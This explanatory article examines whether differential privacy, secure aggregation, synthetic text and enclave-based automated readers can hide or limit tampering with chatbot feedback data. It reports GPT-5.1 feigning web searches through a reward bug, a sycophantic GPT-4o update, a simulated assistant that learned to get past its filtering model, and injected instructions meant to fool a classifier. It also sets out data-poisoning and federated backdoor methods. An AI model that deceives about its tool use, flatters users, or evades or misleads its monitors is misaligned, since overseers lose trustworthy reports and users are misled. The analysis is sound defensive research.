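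The approach also exposed a behaviour nobody had planned to look for. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI describes how a bug in training rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This "calculator hacking" made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release, but it had already appeared in tests built entirely from conversations with the older GPT-5. Software scanned the conversations, so the discovery depended more on which conversations were chosen than on human readers.

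## Does a privacy guarantee hide tampering or limit it?

A person who reads the right conversation may recognise a dishonest vote. Differential privacy makes this much harder because it prevents any single record from noticeably changing the results that staff see, and it protects a vote cast to spread a lie as much as a question about a diagnosis. But if the developer also trains the model with differential privacy, the same inequality that hides the dishonest vote from staff prevents it from noticeably changing the model.

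### The limit on detection and the limit on influence

Suppose an auditor receives only differentially private statistics about a million ratings, and runs a test that raises an alarm if something looks wrong. With δ at zero, changing one rating can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most e^ε. Changing k ratings, one after another, can multiply it by that factor k times, so

detection rate ≤ e^(kε) × false-alarm rate

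The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when nobody has tampered with the data, and the detection rate is the chance of an alarm when somebody has changed k ratings. The table uses an ε of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Ratings changed | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

For five ratings the formula gives 148 per cent, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. The 99.3 per cent comes from applying the same inequality to the chance that the test raises no alarm. With five ratings, the guarantee hardly restricts the auditor.

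These figures are an upper limit on how well any test could detect tampering, and they don't show how to build a test that reaches that limit. For example, an auditor who counts refusals will not detect fifty votes for a false financial story, however weak the privacy guarantee is.

A smaller ε hides more records. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the ceiling on the detection rate stays below 100 per cent for up to about 4.6/ε changed records, or 46 records when ε is 0.1 and 460 when it is 0.01. If someone planted 250 dishonest votes, the best possible test would catch them at most 12 per cent of the time with an ε of 0.01, while an ε of 0.1 would not limit detection.

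The limit on influence has the same form. Private training adds noise, so the finished model varies from run to run, and any given behaviour has some chance of appearing:

chance of the behaviour after tampering ≤ e^(kε) × chance without tampering

If one training run in 1,000 on untampered data would produce a model that recommends insecure code, changing three records at an ε of 1 can raise that chance to at most 2 per cent. The guarantee limits how much tampering multiplies the chance of a behaviour, so it is most useful against behaviour that would otherwise be very rare.

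A developer can have either limit without the other, because one depends on how it audits the data and the other on how it trains the model.

| | Auditor can examine the records | Auditor gets only private results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Tampering is open to discovery; its effect has no limit | The guarantee may hide tampering; its effect has no limit |
| Private training | Tampering is open to discovery; its effect is limited | The guarantee may hide tampering; its effect is limited |

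The worst combination is a private audit with ordinary training. A developer could easily end up with it, for example by studying conversations through Urania and then training on them in the usual way. If the training is private too, a tamperer who changes few enough records to stay hidden from the audit has also changed too few to have much effect on the model.

### Attacks on privately trained models

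Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what the inequality means for an attacker. Their attacker knows the training data and the training algorithm, though not the random noise, and may alter, add or delete up to k records. They give each trained model a cost, which is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. If J is the average cost over the noise, and costs cannot be negative, then

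J(after tampering) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(before tampering)

An attacker must therefore change at least ln(10)/ε records to cut the cost to a tenth. That is 3 records when ε is 1 and 24 when ε is 0.1. The protection is weaker when δ is above zero, as in most private training of neural networks. An attacker who changes enough records may then be able to reduce the cost to zero, which is impossible when δ is zero.

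Ma and colleagues tested this on statistical models far simpler than a chatbot. With an ε of 0.1 and 317 artificial data points, changing 10 points had little effect, but the attacks grew stronger as the number rose to 100. With data on 1,598 red wines and an ε of 1, changing 100 records raised the predicted quality of the lowest-rated wine. Weaker privacy made attacks easier, as the formula predicts.

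With 100 changed records and an ε of 1, the formula allows a factor of e^100, so the wine model had no guaranteed protection. The attacks still did less damage than the formula allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the formula may leave out protective features of the training algorithm, or that stronger attacks exist. Private training may therefore resist more tampering than anyone can prove, but developers cannot rely on that.

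### One record or one user

If one person casts 250 dishonest votes, whether a privacy guarantee hides the votes or limits their effect depends on whether it protects each record or each user. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each record allows the 250 votes together to change a probability by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion, so it neither hides the votes nor limits their effect. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each user counts all 250 votes as one change. The best test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate then detects that person at most 2.7 per cent of the time, and the votes can raise the chance of any behaviour in a privately trained model by a factor of at most 2.7.

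User-level privacy would therefore weaken an attack like the one Hillel and colleagues tested, in which a single user taught a model false facts with a few hundred votes. It would also make the attacker very hard to find.

This assumes that each account belongs to a different person. Someone who spreads the votes over 50 accounts counts as 50 users, and at an ε of 1 both limits disappear. The auditor could then detect the attack in principle, but would still need to test for the right thing. A developer that removes user identifiers has to cap each account's influence first, or keep another code that links the account's ratings.

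The cap applies to honest users as well. If only one person reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a rare illness, a privately trained model can learn very little from that report.

### Noise added on the user's device

So far the developer has received true votes and added noise afterwards. In local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise before sending anything, so the developer never receives the true vote. This protects users better from the developer but gives attackers much more power.

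*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains why, using randomised response, the oldest method of this kind. A thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. The device sends the true vote with probability (1 + ε)/2 and the opposite vote otherwise. (In this version the formal privacy guarantee is about 2ε.) If ε is 0.1, the device sends the true vote 55 per cent of the time. The average message is then a tenth of the average vote, so the server multiplies it by ten to correct for the noise.

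An attacker can modify the app to skip the noise and always send a thumbs-up, and the server will multiply that message by ten too. If m attackers out of n users send +1 when their devices would have sent −1, the estimated average rises by

2m/(εn)

With 100 attackers among 10,000 users and an ε of 0.1, the average rises by 0.2, which adds 10 percentage points to the estimated approval rate. If the same 100 people had only lied about their opinions and let the app add its noise, they would have added 1 point. The noise alone typically causes an error of about 5 points, so analysts would easily notice the attack's effect but would struggle to tell it from a real change in opinion.

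No cleverer method avoids this. Cheu and colleagues prove that when each device sends its message without further exchanges, the error in estimating an average is at least of the order of

1/(ε√n) + m/(εn)

where the first part comes from the noise and the second from the attackers. More honest users reduce the first part quickly, but the second depends on the attackers' share of all users. Surveys with many possible answers are worse off. If users can report any of d words, attackers can distort the estimated frequencies by roughly m√d/(εn). With 10,000 words and an ε of 1, about 1 per cent of users could make the results meaningless, if we ignore constant factors.

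The limit on influence does not help here because it applies only to users whose devices add the noise as instructed. When the server adds the noise, an attacker cannot skip it. Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend either verifying that each device runs the correct software or using cryptography to add the noise so that no single user controls it.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, extended the analysis to the comparisons used to train language models. In their version the device keeps the user's true choice between two answers with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73 per cent at an ε of 1, and otherwise reverses it. An adversary also corrupts a share α of the choices, either before the noise (for example by lying in an unmodified app) or after it (by altering the message or the stored data). Leaving out constants,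 the resulting error is at most about

- α + c(ε)/√n if the tampering comes before the noise
- c(ε) × α + c(ε)/√n if the tampering comes after the noise

Here c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) is the factor by which training must scale up the choices to correct for the noise. It is 2.2 at an ε of 1, 4.1 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.1. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the term with √n but not the term with α. These formulas assume a linear reward and data varied enough to reveal every part of it. Without that variety, √α replaces α.

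Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the order by training GPT2-large, a small, old model, on 1,697 artificial comparisons between cautious and risky financial advice. They corrupted 10 per cent of the choices at random and measured how often another model chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

| ε | Win rate, tampering before noise | Win rate, tampering after noise |
|---|---|---|
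| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The differences are in the direction the theory predicts and grow as privacy gets stronger, but they are not much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 3 to 5 points. A deliberate attacker would also choose which comparisons to corrupt, which could do more damage than random flips.

A developer that adds noise on users' devices has to protect the app and the stored messages from tampering, because a false message sent after the noise is added does more harm than a false vote cast before it.

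### Updates that the server cannot see

In federated learning, secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the phones' updates, so it hides an abnormal update along with the rest.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed how much an attacker could gain from this. Suppose the server averages the updates from 100 phones. An attacker can train a corrupted model, multiply its difference from the shared model by 100 and submit the result. Averaging divides that update by 100, so the shared model ends up close to the corrupted one. In a word-prediction test, one phone in one round could make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and the model remained about as accurate on other text. An update 100 times the normal size would be easy to spot, but the server cannot inspect individual updates.

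They also tried adding user-level differential privacy. With 1,000 phones in a round, the attack still worked if the attacker controlled at least 50. Stricter limits on update size and more noise stopped it, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Cryptographers have since found a way to check updates without looking at them. In the system that Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built, each phone sends its encrypted update with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that the update w is no longer than a fixed limit B:

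√(w₁² + w₂² + … ) ≤ B

Checks like this also make the privacy guarantee's limit on influence more reliable. That limit holds only if every phone keeps its update within bounds, and under secure aggregation the server cannot shorten an oversized update itself. In *PRECAD* (2021), two servers jointly verify the length of each update, then rely on differential privacy to limit what the total reveals.

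Lycklama and colleagues tested length limits on small image-recognition models. The limits stopped an attacker with one device from taking over the model in one round. They also stopped an attacker who took part in every round from making the model misread ordinary sevens as ones. They were much less effective when the attacker chose rare images, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest participants had similar images to counteract the attack. An attacker who votes on an obscure subject has the same advantage, since hardly any honest users will vote on it.

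More recent work has mainly made the checks more efficient and harder to evade. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) needs three exchanges between server and phones, compared with 9 to 13 for 1,000 phones in an earlier system with comparable protection. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has participants rescale every update to a fixed length and can require them to prove they did.

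A valid proof shows that an update has a permitted size, but not that the data behind it was reported honestly. *Armadillo* acknowledges that malicious participants can still misreport their inputs within the permitted range. Someone who casts dishonest votes in an unmodified app will produce an update of normal size and a correct proof.

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives up a little privacy to make tampering easier to detect. The server assigns phones to random groups, sees the total of each group's updates and looks for groups that differ from the others. Smaller groups make an abnormal update easier to notice, but their totals reveal more about the people in them.

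### Training language models on private ratings

The limit on influence is useful only if developers can train good models under it. The standard technique for private training caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds noise to every weight, and it works poorly on comparisons between answers. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, applied it to a model with 3 billion parameters at an ε of 16. In 55 per cent of new comparisons, the trained model favoured the answer that people had chosen, compared with 64 per cent after ordinary training and 50 per cent for guessing. Private training also took six times as long. Even with this loss of quality, the limit on tampering was too weak to be useful, because an ε of 16 allows a single record to multiply a probability by almost 9 million.

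PrivDPO, the paper's own method, does much better because it protects less information, hiding only which answer the person preferred and treating the prompt and both answers as public. Reversing that choice can change the training step in only one direction, so the method needs noise only in that direction. The table shows how often the trained models favoured the answer people had chosen in a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic.

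| Model | Ordinary training | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |

At an ε of 1, the loss is between 1 and 3 points. Jiang and colleagues also trained models with up to 32 billion parameters this way, and they believe these are the largest anyone has aligned under a rigorous privacy guarantee for users' preferences.

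The guarantee fits paid annotators who compare prepared answers better than it fits chatbot users, whose conversations are themselves private. It limits the effect of reversing a choice when the text stays the same, but a dishonest user also writes the prompt that draws out the answer. Before learning from preferences, PrivDPO trains the model to imitate both answers equally, with no noise, so a planted falsehood would enter the training at that stage even if nobody had voted for it. The guarantee also covers only one comparison at a time, so it doesn't meaningfully limit a user who submits 250 of them.

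Other methods protect different parts of the process. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds noise only when training the reward model, which is then used to train the chat model. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this method got better results than earlier private methods. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) adds noise to the preferences themselves. Its trained model scored 0.530 at an ε of 0.1 and 0.607 at an ε of 2, compared with 0.704 for a standard method without privacy.

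All three teams used public datasets, so they did not have to deal with users who hold several accounts, rate hundreds of answers or try to manipulate the model. Their results show that private training on preferences is becoming practical, at least when only the choice needs protection. Limiting a determined tamperer would require a guarantee that covers everything one user contributes to a live chatbot, and the results do not show how practical that would be.

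### Harmful preferences that many users share

None of these methods addresses honest ratings that reward the wrong thing. For the 2,000 approval-seekers in the earlier example of an advice chatbot, k is 2,000, and no practical ε hides their preference or limits its influence. By design, differential privacy protects individuals while preserving what is true of a large group. Cryptographic checks would accept all of these ratings, since each comes from a real person using an unmodified app.

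Private training would therefore probably not have prevented a failure like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, if the ratings contributed to it as OpenAI believes. Jiang and colleagues judge a private model largely by how closely it follows the raters' choices, so a model trained on the ratings of people who enjoy flattery would score well for learning to flatter them.

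## Can synthetic examples or automated readers replace human inspection?

Under differential privacy, a widely shared preference, such as a taste for flattery, is still visible in principle, but someone has to see what the preferred answers look like. To avoid having staff read the originals, developers have tried generating artificial examples that resemble the private data, having a language model read the data inside a secure enclave, or learning only which subjects cause problems and commissioning new examples about them.

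### Debugging with artificial data

In 2019, Augenstein and colleagues gave the first general account of how to debug a model whose training data nobody may inspect. They listed six tasks for which engineers normally read records and noted that a program can select the right records for each task.

| Task | Records an engineer would normally read |
|---|---|
| Check that the data makes sense | Random training examples |
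| Find out why a model makes mistakes | Examples it misclassified |
| Investigate unknown words or categories | Examples that contain them |
| Investigate poor results for some users or groups | Examples from those users or groups |
| Label data by hand | Unlabelled training examples |
| Detect bias in the training data | Examples common in real use but rare in training |

The system trains a generative model on the selected records, using federated learning and user-level differential privacy, and an engineer reads the generator's output instead of the records themselves. Careful selection can make a rare fault easier to find. For example, if a bug affects 1 per cent of records but causes half of a model's mistakes, half of the misclassified records will show it. But the privacy guarantee gets weaker as the selected group shrinks, because each person in it has more influence on the generator.

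Augenstein and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated phone keyboard that predicts the next word. They took posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and simulated a bug by joining the first two words in 10 per cent of the sentences, so that "I have" became a single unknown word. They then trained one generator on whole sentences and another only on unknown words, with an ε of 9.22. The sentence generator produced more unknown words than usual at the start of sentences. The word generator's output revealed the cause, since seven of its ten most likely words contained a space, such as "i have" and "you can", compared with none without the bug.

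When the bug affected only 1 per cent of sentences, none of the generator's 20 most likely words contained a space. Scaling down from the 10 per cent test, "i have" would have made up slightly less than one in 1,000 generated words, too few to make the list, where the twentieth word made up about 1.6 in 1,000. The overall share of unknown words rose only from 6.52 to 6.63 per cent, so an engineer might never have started looking. A search for words with spaces might have revealed the bug, but only an engineer who already suspected it would have thought to run one.

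The other experiment simulated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A bug swapped black and white on half of the phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on data from users whose handwriting the app read well and another on data from users whose handwriting it read badly. Comparing the two sets of images made the bug obvious, although the images were crude.

This simulation had no meaningful privacy, with an ε of about 10 million. It used 3,400 people, ten in each round. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that an app with 2 million users, 1,000 of them in each round, could produce images of the same quality with an ε between 1.48 and 2.38, though they did not run the experiment at that size. The averaged update would contain the same amount of noise, but each phone would contribute a hundredth as much to the update.

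Both bugs damaged the data in a way that a person could recognise from a few examples, and in each case an ordinary error count had already shown that something was wrong. An auditor may have neither advantage when a chatbot becomes more flattering. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their generators would also need to work when a fault affects only a small share of the data, but they leave this problem unsolved. Five years later, *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, 2024) compared nearly 100 papers and still listed training across large numbers of devices as an open problem.

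### Private synthetic text

Language models have since made artificial text far more realistic. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by Google researchers, concludes that private fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text when a developer has enough data and computing power. The developer takes a model already trained on public text and trains it further on the private records with differential privacy. Without differential privacy, the model might repeat records it had memorised. The trained model can write as many examples as the developer wants, and staff may read, filter and label them, which they could not do with the originals.

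*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, published by Apple in April 2025, describes a method that needs no training on private text. To improve email summaries, Apple has a language model write a large set of invented emails, such as an invitation to play tennis. It sends their embeddings to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise added, which invented email is closest. Apple learns only which invented emails are selected most often. It can then write variations on those emails, for example replacing tennis with soccer, and repeat the process.

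Apple's staff can read all of these synthetic emails, because a model wrote them. But a device votes for the closest email even if none is very close. Suppose a developer used the same method on chatbot conversations, and the chatbot had told someone to stop taking a medicine. If the closest synthetic conversation was about booking a doctor's appointment, the device would vote for that, and the dangerous advice would be counted as appointment booking. Apple describes its embeddings as capturing features such as language, topic and length, none of which shows whether advice is sound.

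*DP-RFT* (2026) uses the private records only to score generated text, and trains a model to write text that scores well. Its tests included chat logs, so the method is closer to what an auditor of a chatbot would need.

### Do rare faults survive?

These methods hide rare text on purpose. When Apple studies requests to Genmoji, its custom emoji tool, it adds enough noise that a term becomes visible only if hundreds of people use it. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to keep synthetic text from even resembling a rare original. The system converts each user's text into an embedding, groups similar embeddings and lets each user take part with a fixed probability. It drops groups with too few participants, averages the embeddings in each remaining group, adds noise and turns the average back into text.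 On four datasets, the synthetic text was about as useful as text from the best method that lets one company hold all the originals.

Bao and colleagues set the minimum group size with a simple rule:

minimum participants = chance of taking part × number of similar texts required

Suppose a developer wants to hide any text unless there are at least 300 similar ones, and each user has a 10 per cent chance of taking part. The minimum among participants is then 30. If 250 users received the same harmful advice, about 25 would take part on average, and the group would reach the minimum only about one time in six. A much larger group might not reveal the fault either, because the system publishes an average. If 5 per cent of conversations about medicines contained dangerous advice, the average would mostly reflect the other 95 per cent.

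Unusual records are both the hardest to imitate accurately and the easiest to link to a person, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the privacy of synthetic data. A developer therefore cannot easily relax the protection for them. The paper also warns that overall quality scores hide what happens to small groups. Researchers usually judge synthetic data by how closely its statistics match the original's and how well it trains another model. Neither score would change much if a few hundred conversations in a million disappeared. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend testing synthetic data for the specific purpose it will serve. For an auditor, that would mean planting a known fault at several rates and checking at which rate a reader stops noticing it, as Augenstein and colleagues did with the joined words.

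Tone may also be hard to judge from synthetic examples. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) found that private fine-tuning makes a model's language worse. An auditor checking whether a chatbot had become more flattering could have trouble telling a change in its style from damage done by the noise added for privacy.

Even if synthetic conversations matched real ones perfectly, people would have to read just as many to find a rare fault by chance. But the developer could share the reading with outside experts who would never get permission to read the real conversations.

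When synthetic conversations leave out a fault present in the real ones, how much that matters depends on which the developer trains on. If it trains on the real conversations and uses synthetic ones only for auditing, the model can learn a fault that no auditor could see. If it trains only on the synthetic text, staff can read everything the model learns from at that stage, and the missing fault cannot reach the model through that text. The model might still pick up the generator's own habits, since experiments on subliminal learning showed that models can pass on traits through text that looks innocent.

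### A language model that reads inside an enclave

A developer can also have a program read the real conversations that no person can read. Google does this for Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones, with a system that Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*.

Suppose someone dictates a reminder to call an insurance office. If the user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone may encrypt the transcript and upload it with an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service running in an enclave gives the decryption key only to those programs. Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, also runs in an enclave, where it answers a question about the transcript, such as what kind of recording it is. The system totals the answers from many users, adds noise and releases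 only the noisy totals. In an example from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026), the results include "reminder" and "business meeting" but leave out a rare "alien encounter".

Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the access policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. Outsiders can compile Google's published code and compare it with the log. The policy sets the strength of the privacy guarantee and the number of times the system may use each upload. These checks let outsiders confirm that the approved programs release only noisy totals.

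The policy lets Google supply the prompt and the model's weights while the program is running. This is safe for privacy because any question produces only noisy totals. An auditor could ask one week whether users seem frustrated and the next whether the assistant flatters them. But the proof covers only the audit's privacy, so if a company announced that its assistant rarely flatters anyone, the public log would not show what it had asked or whether the model had answered correctly.

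Users still have to trust several things that the log cannot prove:

- The chip maker must be competent and must not be working with Google. Google Research and Tandon both acknowledge known weaknesses in current enclaves.
- Someone running the servers might learn something from the size of encrypted files, the timing of programs or their patterns of memory use.
- Outsiders cannot verify that Google deletes uploads on time.
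- Some uploads may be fake. Differential privacy limits what they can expose about a real person, but they can still distort the totals.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design that adds cryptographic aggregation to the enclaves so that users need to trust any single party less.

The privacy guarantee also depends on how often people upload. Google Research gives an ε of 1 per user for its published chart of Recorder topics. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate record, so the figure holds per user only if each person's phone uploads once in the period. They plan to let the system group a person's uploads together.

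So far, Google has mainly published findings about what people record, which reveal little about how its models behave. Google Research suggests that a model in the enclave could compare Recorder's summaries with the transcripts and rate their accuracy, which would audit the summarizing model itself. In June 2026, Tandon still listed this kind of detailed rating as future work, along with generating synthetic data inside the enclave. The system ran on ordinary processors and handled up to about 100,000 transcripts in a batch. Google wants to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, which need faster chips.

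### When the automated reader is wrong

Cheu and colleagues report no test of how accurately Gemma classifies transcripts. Even a small error rate can distort the result when a fault is uncommon. Let p be the true share of bad conversations, s the share of those that the reader catches, and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. Then

reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

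p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose an automated reader catches 80 per cent of flattering conversations and flags 3 per cent of all conversations as flattering. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of good conversations, the true rate of flattery is about 2.5 per cent. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent, the true rate is about 1.3 per cent, and if it wrongly flags 3 per cent, there may be no flattery at all. The auditor therefore needs to know the false-positive rate precisely, but nobody is allowed to open the conversations to measure it.

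Auditors can estimate f on public conversations, conversations from volunteers, or invented ones with known answers, but none of these is sure to resemble the private data. The outside groups that used Anthropic's clustering tool found some questions that worked on public chats but sometimes failed on Claude conversations. A developer could also run a second reading model in the enclave and publish how often the two disagree. This would expose some errors but miss any that both models make.

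Changes in the reported share over time are more trustworthy than its level. If s and f stay the same, a rise in the reported share means the true share has risen. But a new version of the chatbot can change the reader's error rates, for example by flattering people more subtly.

People may write text to fool the automated reader, for instance by including an instruction to classify the conversation as harmless. Google's system limits the damage by reading each upload separately and resetting the model afterwards, so a misleading text can corrupt only the answer about itself. Clio lacks this protection, and the attack in *CLIOPATRA* exploited this. Even with separate readings, someone who cast 250 dishonest votes could hide all 250 conversations by putting the same instruction in each.

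Reading each upload separately also stops the model from noticing patterns across conversations, such as the early goodbyes of Meta's chatbot.

The chatbot may learn to get past the reader if developers use the reader's outputs in training. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the booking assistant learned to get past the model that filtered its conversations. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the enclave's reader out of the reward signal. They could also run calculations that do not depend on a model's assessment of the text, such as scoring records against persona vectors, and release only the totals with noise added.

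### Learning the topics and commissioning new examples

A developer can avoid training on private conversations and use them only to decide what new data it needs. In an interview published in December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues explained how Anthropic could use Clio to reduce needless refusals. Staff look for clusters of conversations with high refusal rates and judge from each cluster's description whether the requests are harmless. Anthropic then hires people to write training data on those topics and generates more with models. One team member said they were "not using the actual conversations" for this.

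Suppose a cluster shows that Claude often refuses to explain how to "kill" a program that has frozen. Writers can produce several hundred such questions with good answers. Staff can read every example, correct the bad ones, and later remove examples if the model misbehaves. A dishonest user cannot add a vote to this data, although a group of accounts might make a topic look more troublesome than it is.

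The new examples lack much of what made the originals informative. Ponomareva and colleagues expect contractors who talk to an assistant to be more articulate, more similar to one another and more guarded than real users. A contractor writing about debt might state the problem clearly in the first message, whereas a real user in debt might mention it only after an hour of asking about something else. The developer also loses users' ratings and typed corrections. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, such corrections helped models fix faults that an automated judge had missed. It may also be hard to measure how far the new data differs from real use without going back to the private data.

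This approach also requires a symptom that software can count. Refusals are easy to count, but counting flattery requires a classifier to recognise it, like the one Anthropic used to improve Claude's relationship advice.

The statement in that 2024 interview is a poor guide to what Anthropic trains on today, because the company's 2025 consumer terms allow training on users' chats. When it announced those terms, Anthropic said it would use automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" and would not use chats that users had deleted for future training. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the privacy policy in force since 12 January 2026 also permits training on submitted feedback, and on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Staff who can read every commissioned example may therefore still not know what the model is learning from real conversations.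 Apple's stated policy is stricter. It said in April 2025 that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

### What a person can finally look at

| Method | What staff can read | What they cannot check directly |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic text | Every invented example | Whether rare faults have disappeared |
| Automated reader in an enclave | The question, the code and noisy totals | Whether the reader judged a conversation correctly |
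| Commissioned examples | Every new example and a description of the topic behind it | How closely the examples resemble real use |

Synthetic text is the most promising of these for finding common faults that nobody expected, because a person reading it can notice problems they weren't looking for. An enclave is better for finding rare faults that someone can already describe, because its automated reader can examine every upload and the noise barely affects a simple count. Commissioned examples help repair a fault after another method has found it. All three methods could miss a fault that is both rare and unexpected.

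None of these methods identifies the records that caused a fault. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning*, showed that such records can be found under encryption for a much simpler model. In their setting, two companies hold different facts about the same customers and jointly train a model, for example to approve credit cards. If the model rejects half of the wealthy applicants, one company can complain that the figure should be zero. The system then estimates how much each training record contributed to the result and returns the ID numbers of records to delete. In a case study, deleting records this way greatly reduced the gap between women and men in predicted salaries, with very little loss of accuracy.

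The method works for logistic regression, which combines a set of known features into one probability, and it assumes that both companies follow the rules. The study does not show that it would work on a language model with billions of weights. Even if it did, the developer would be deleting records unread and could not tell from a list of ID numbers whether they came from someone tampering with the data or from honest users with an unusual opinion.
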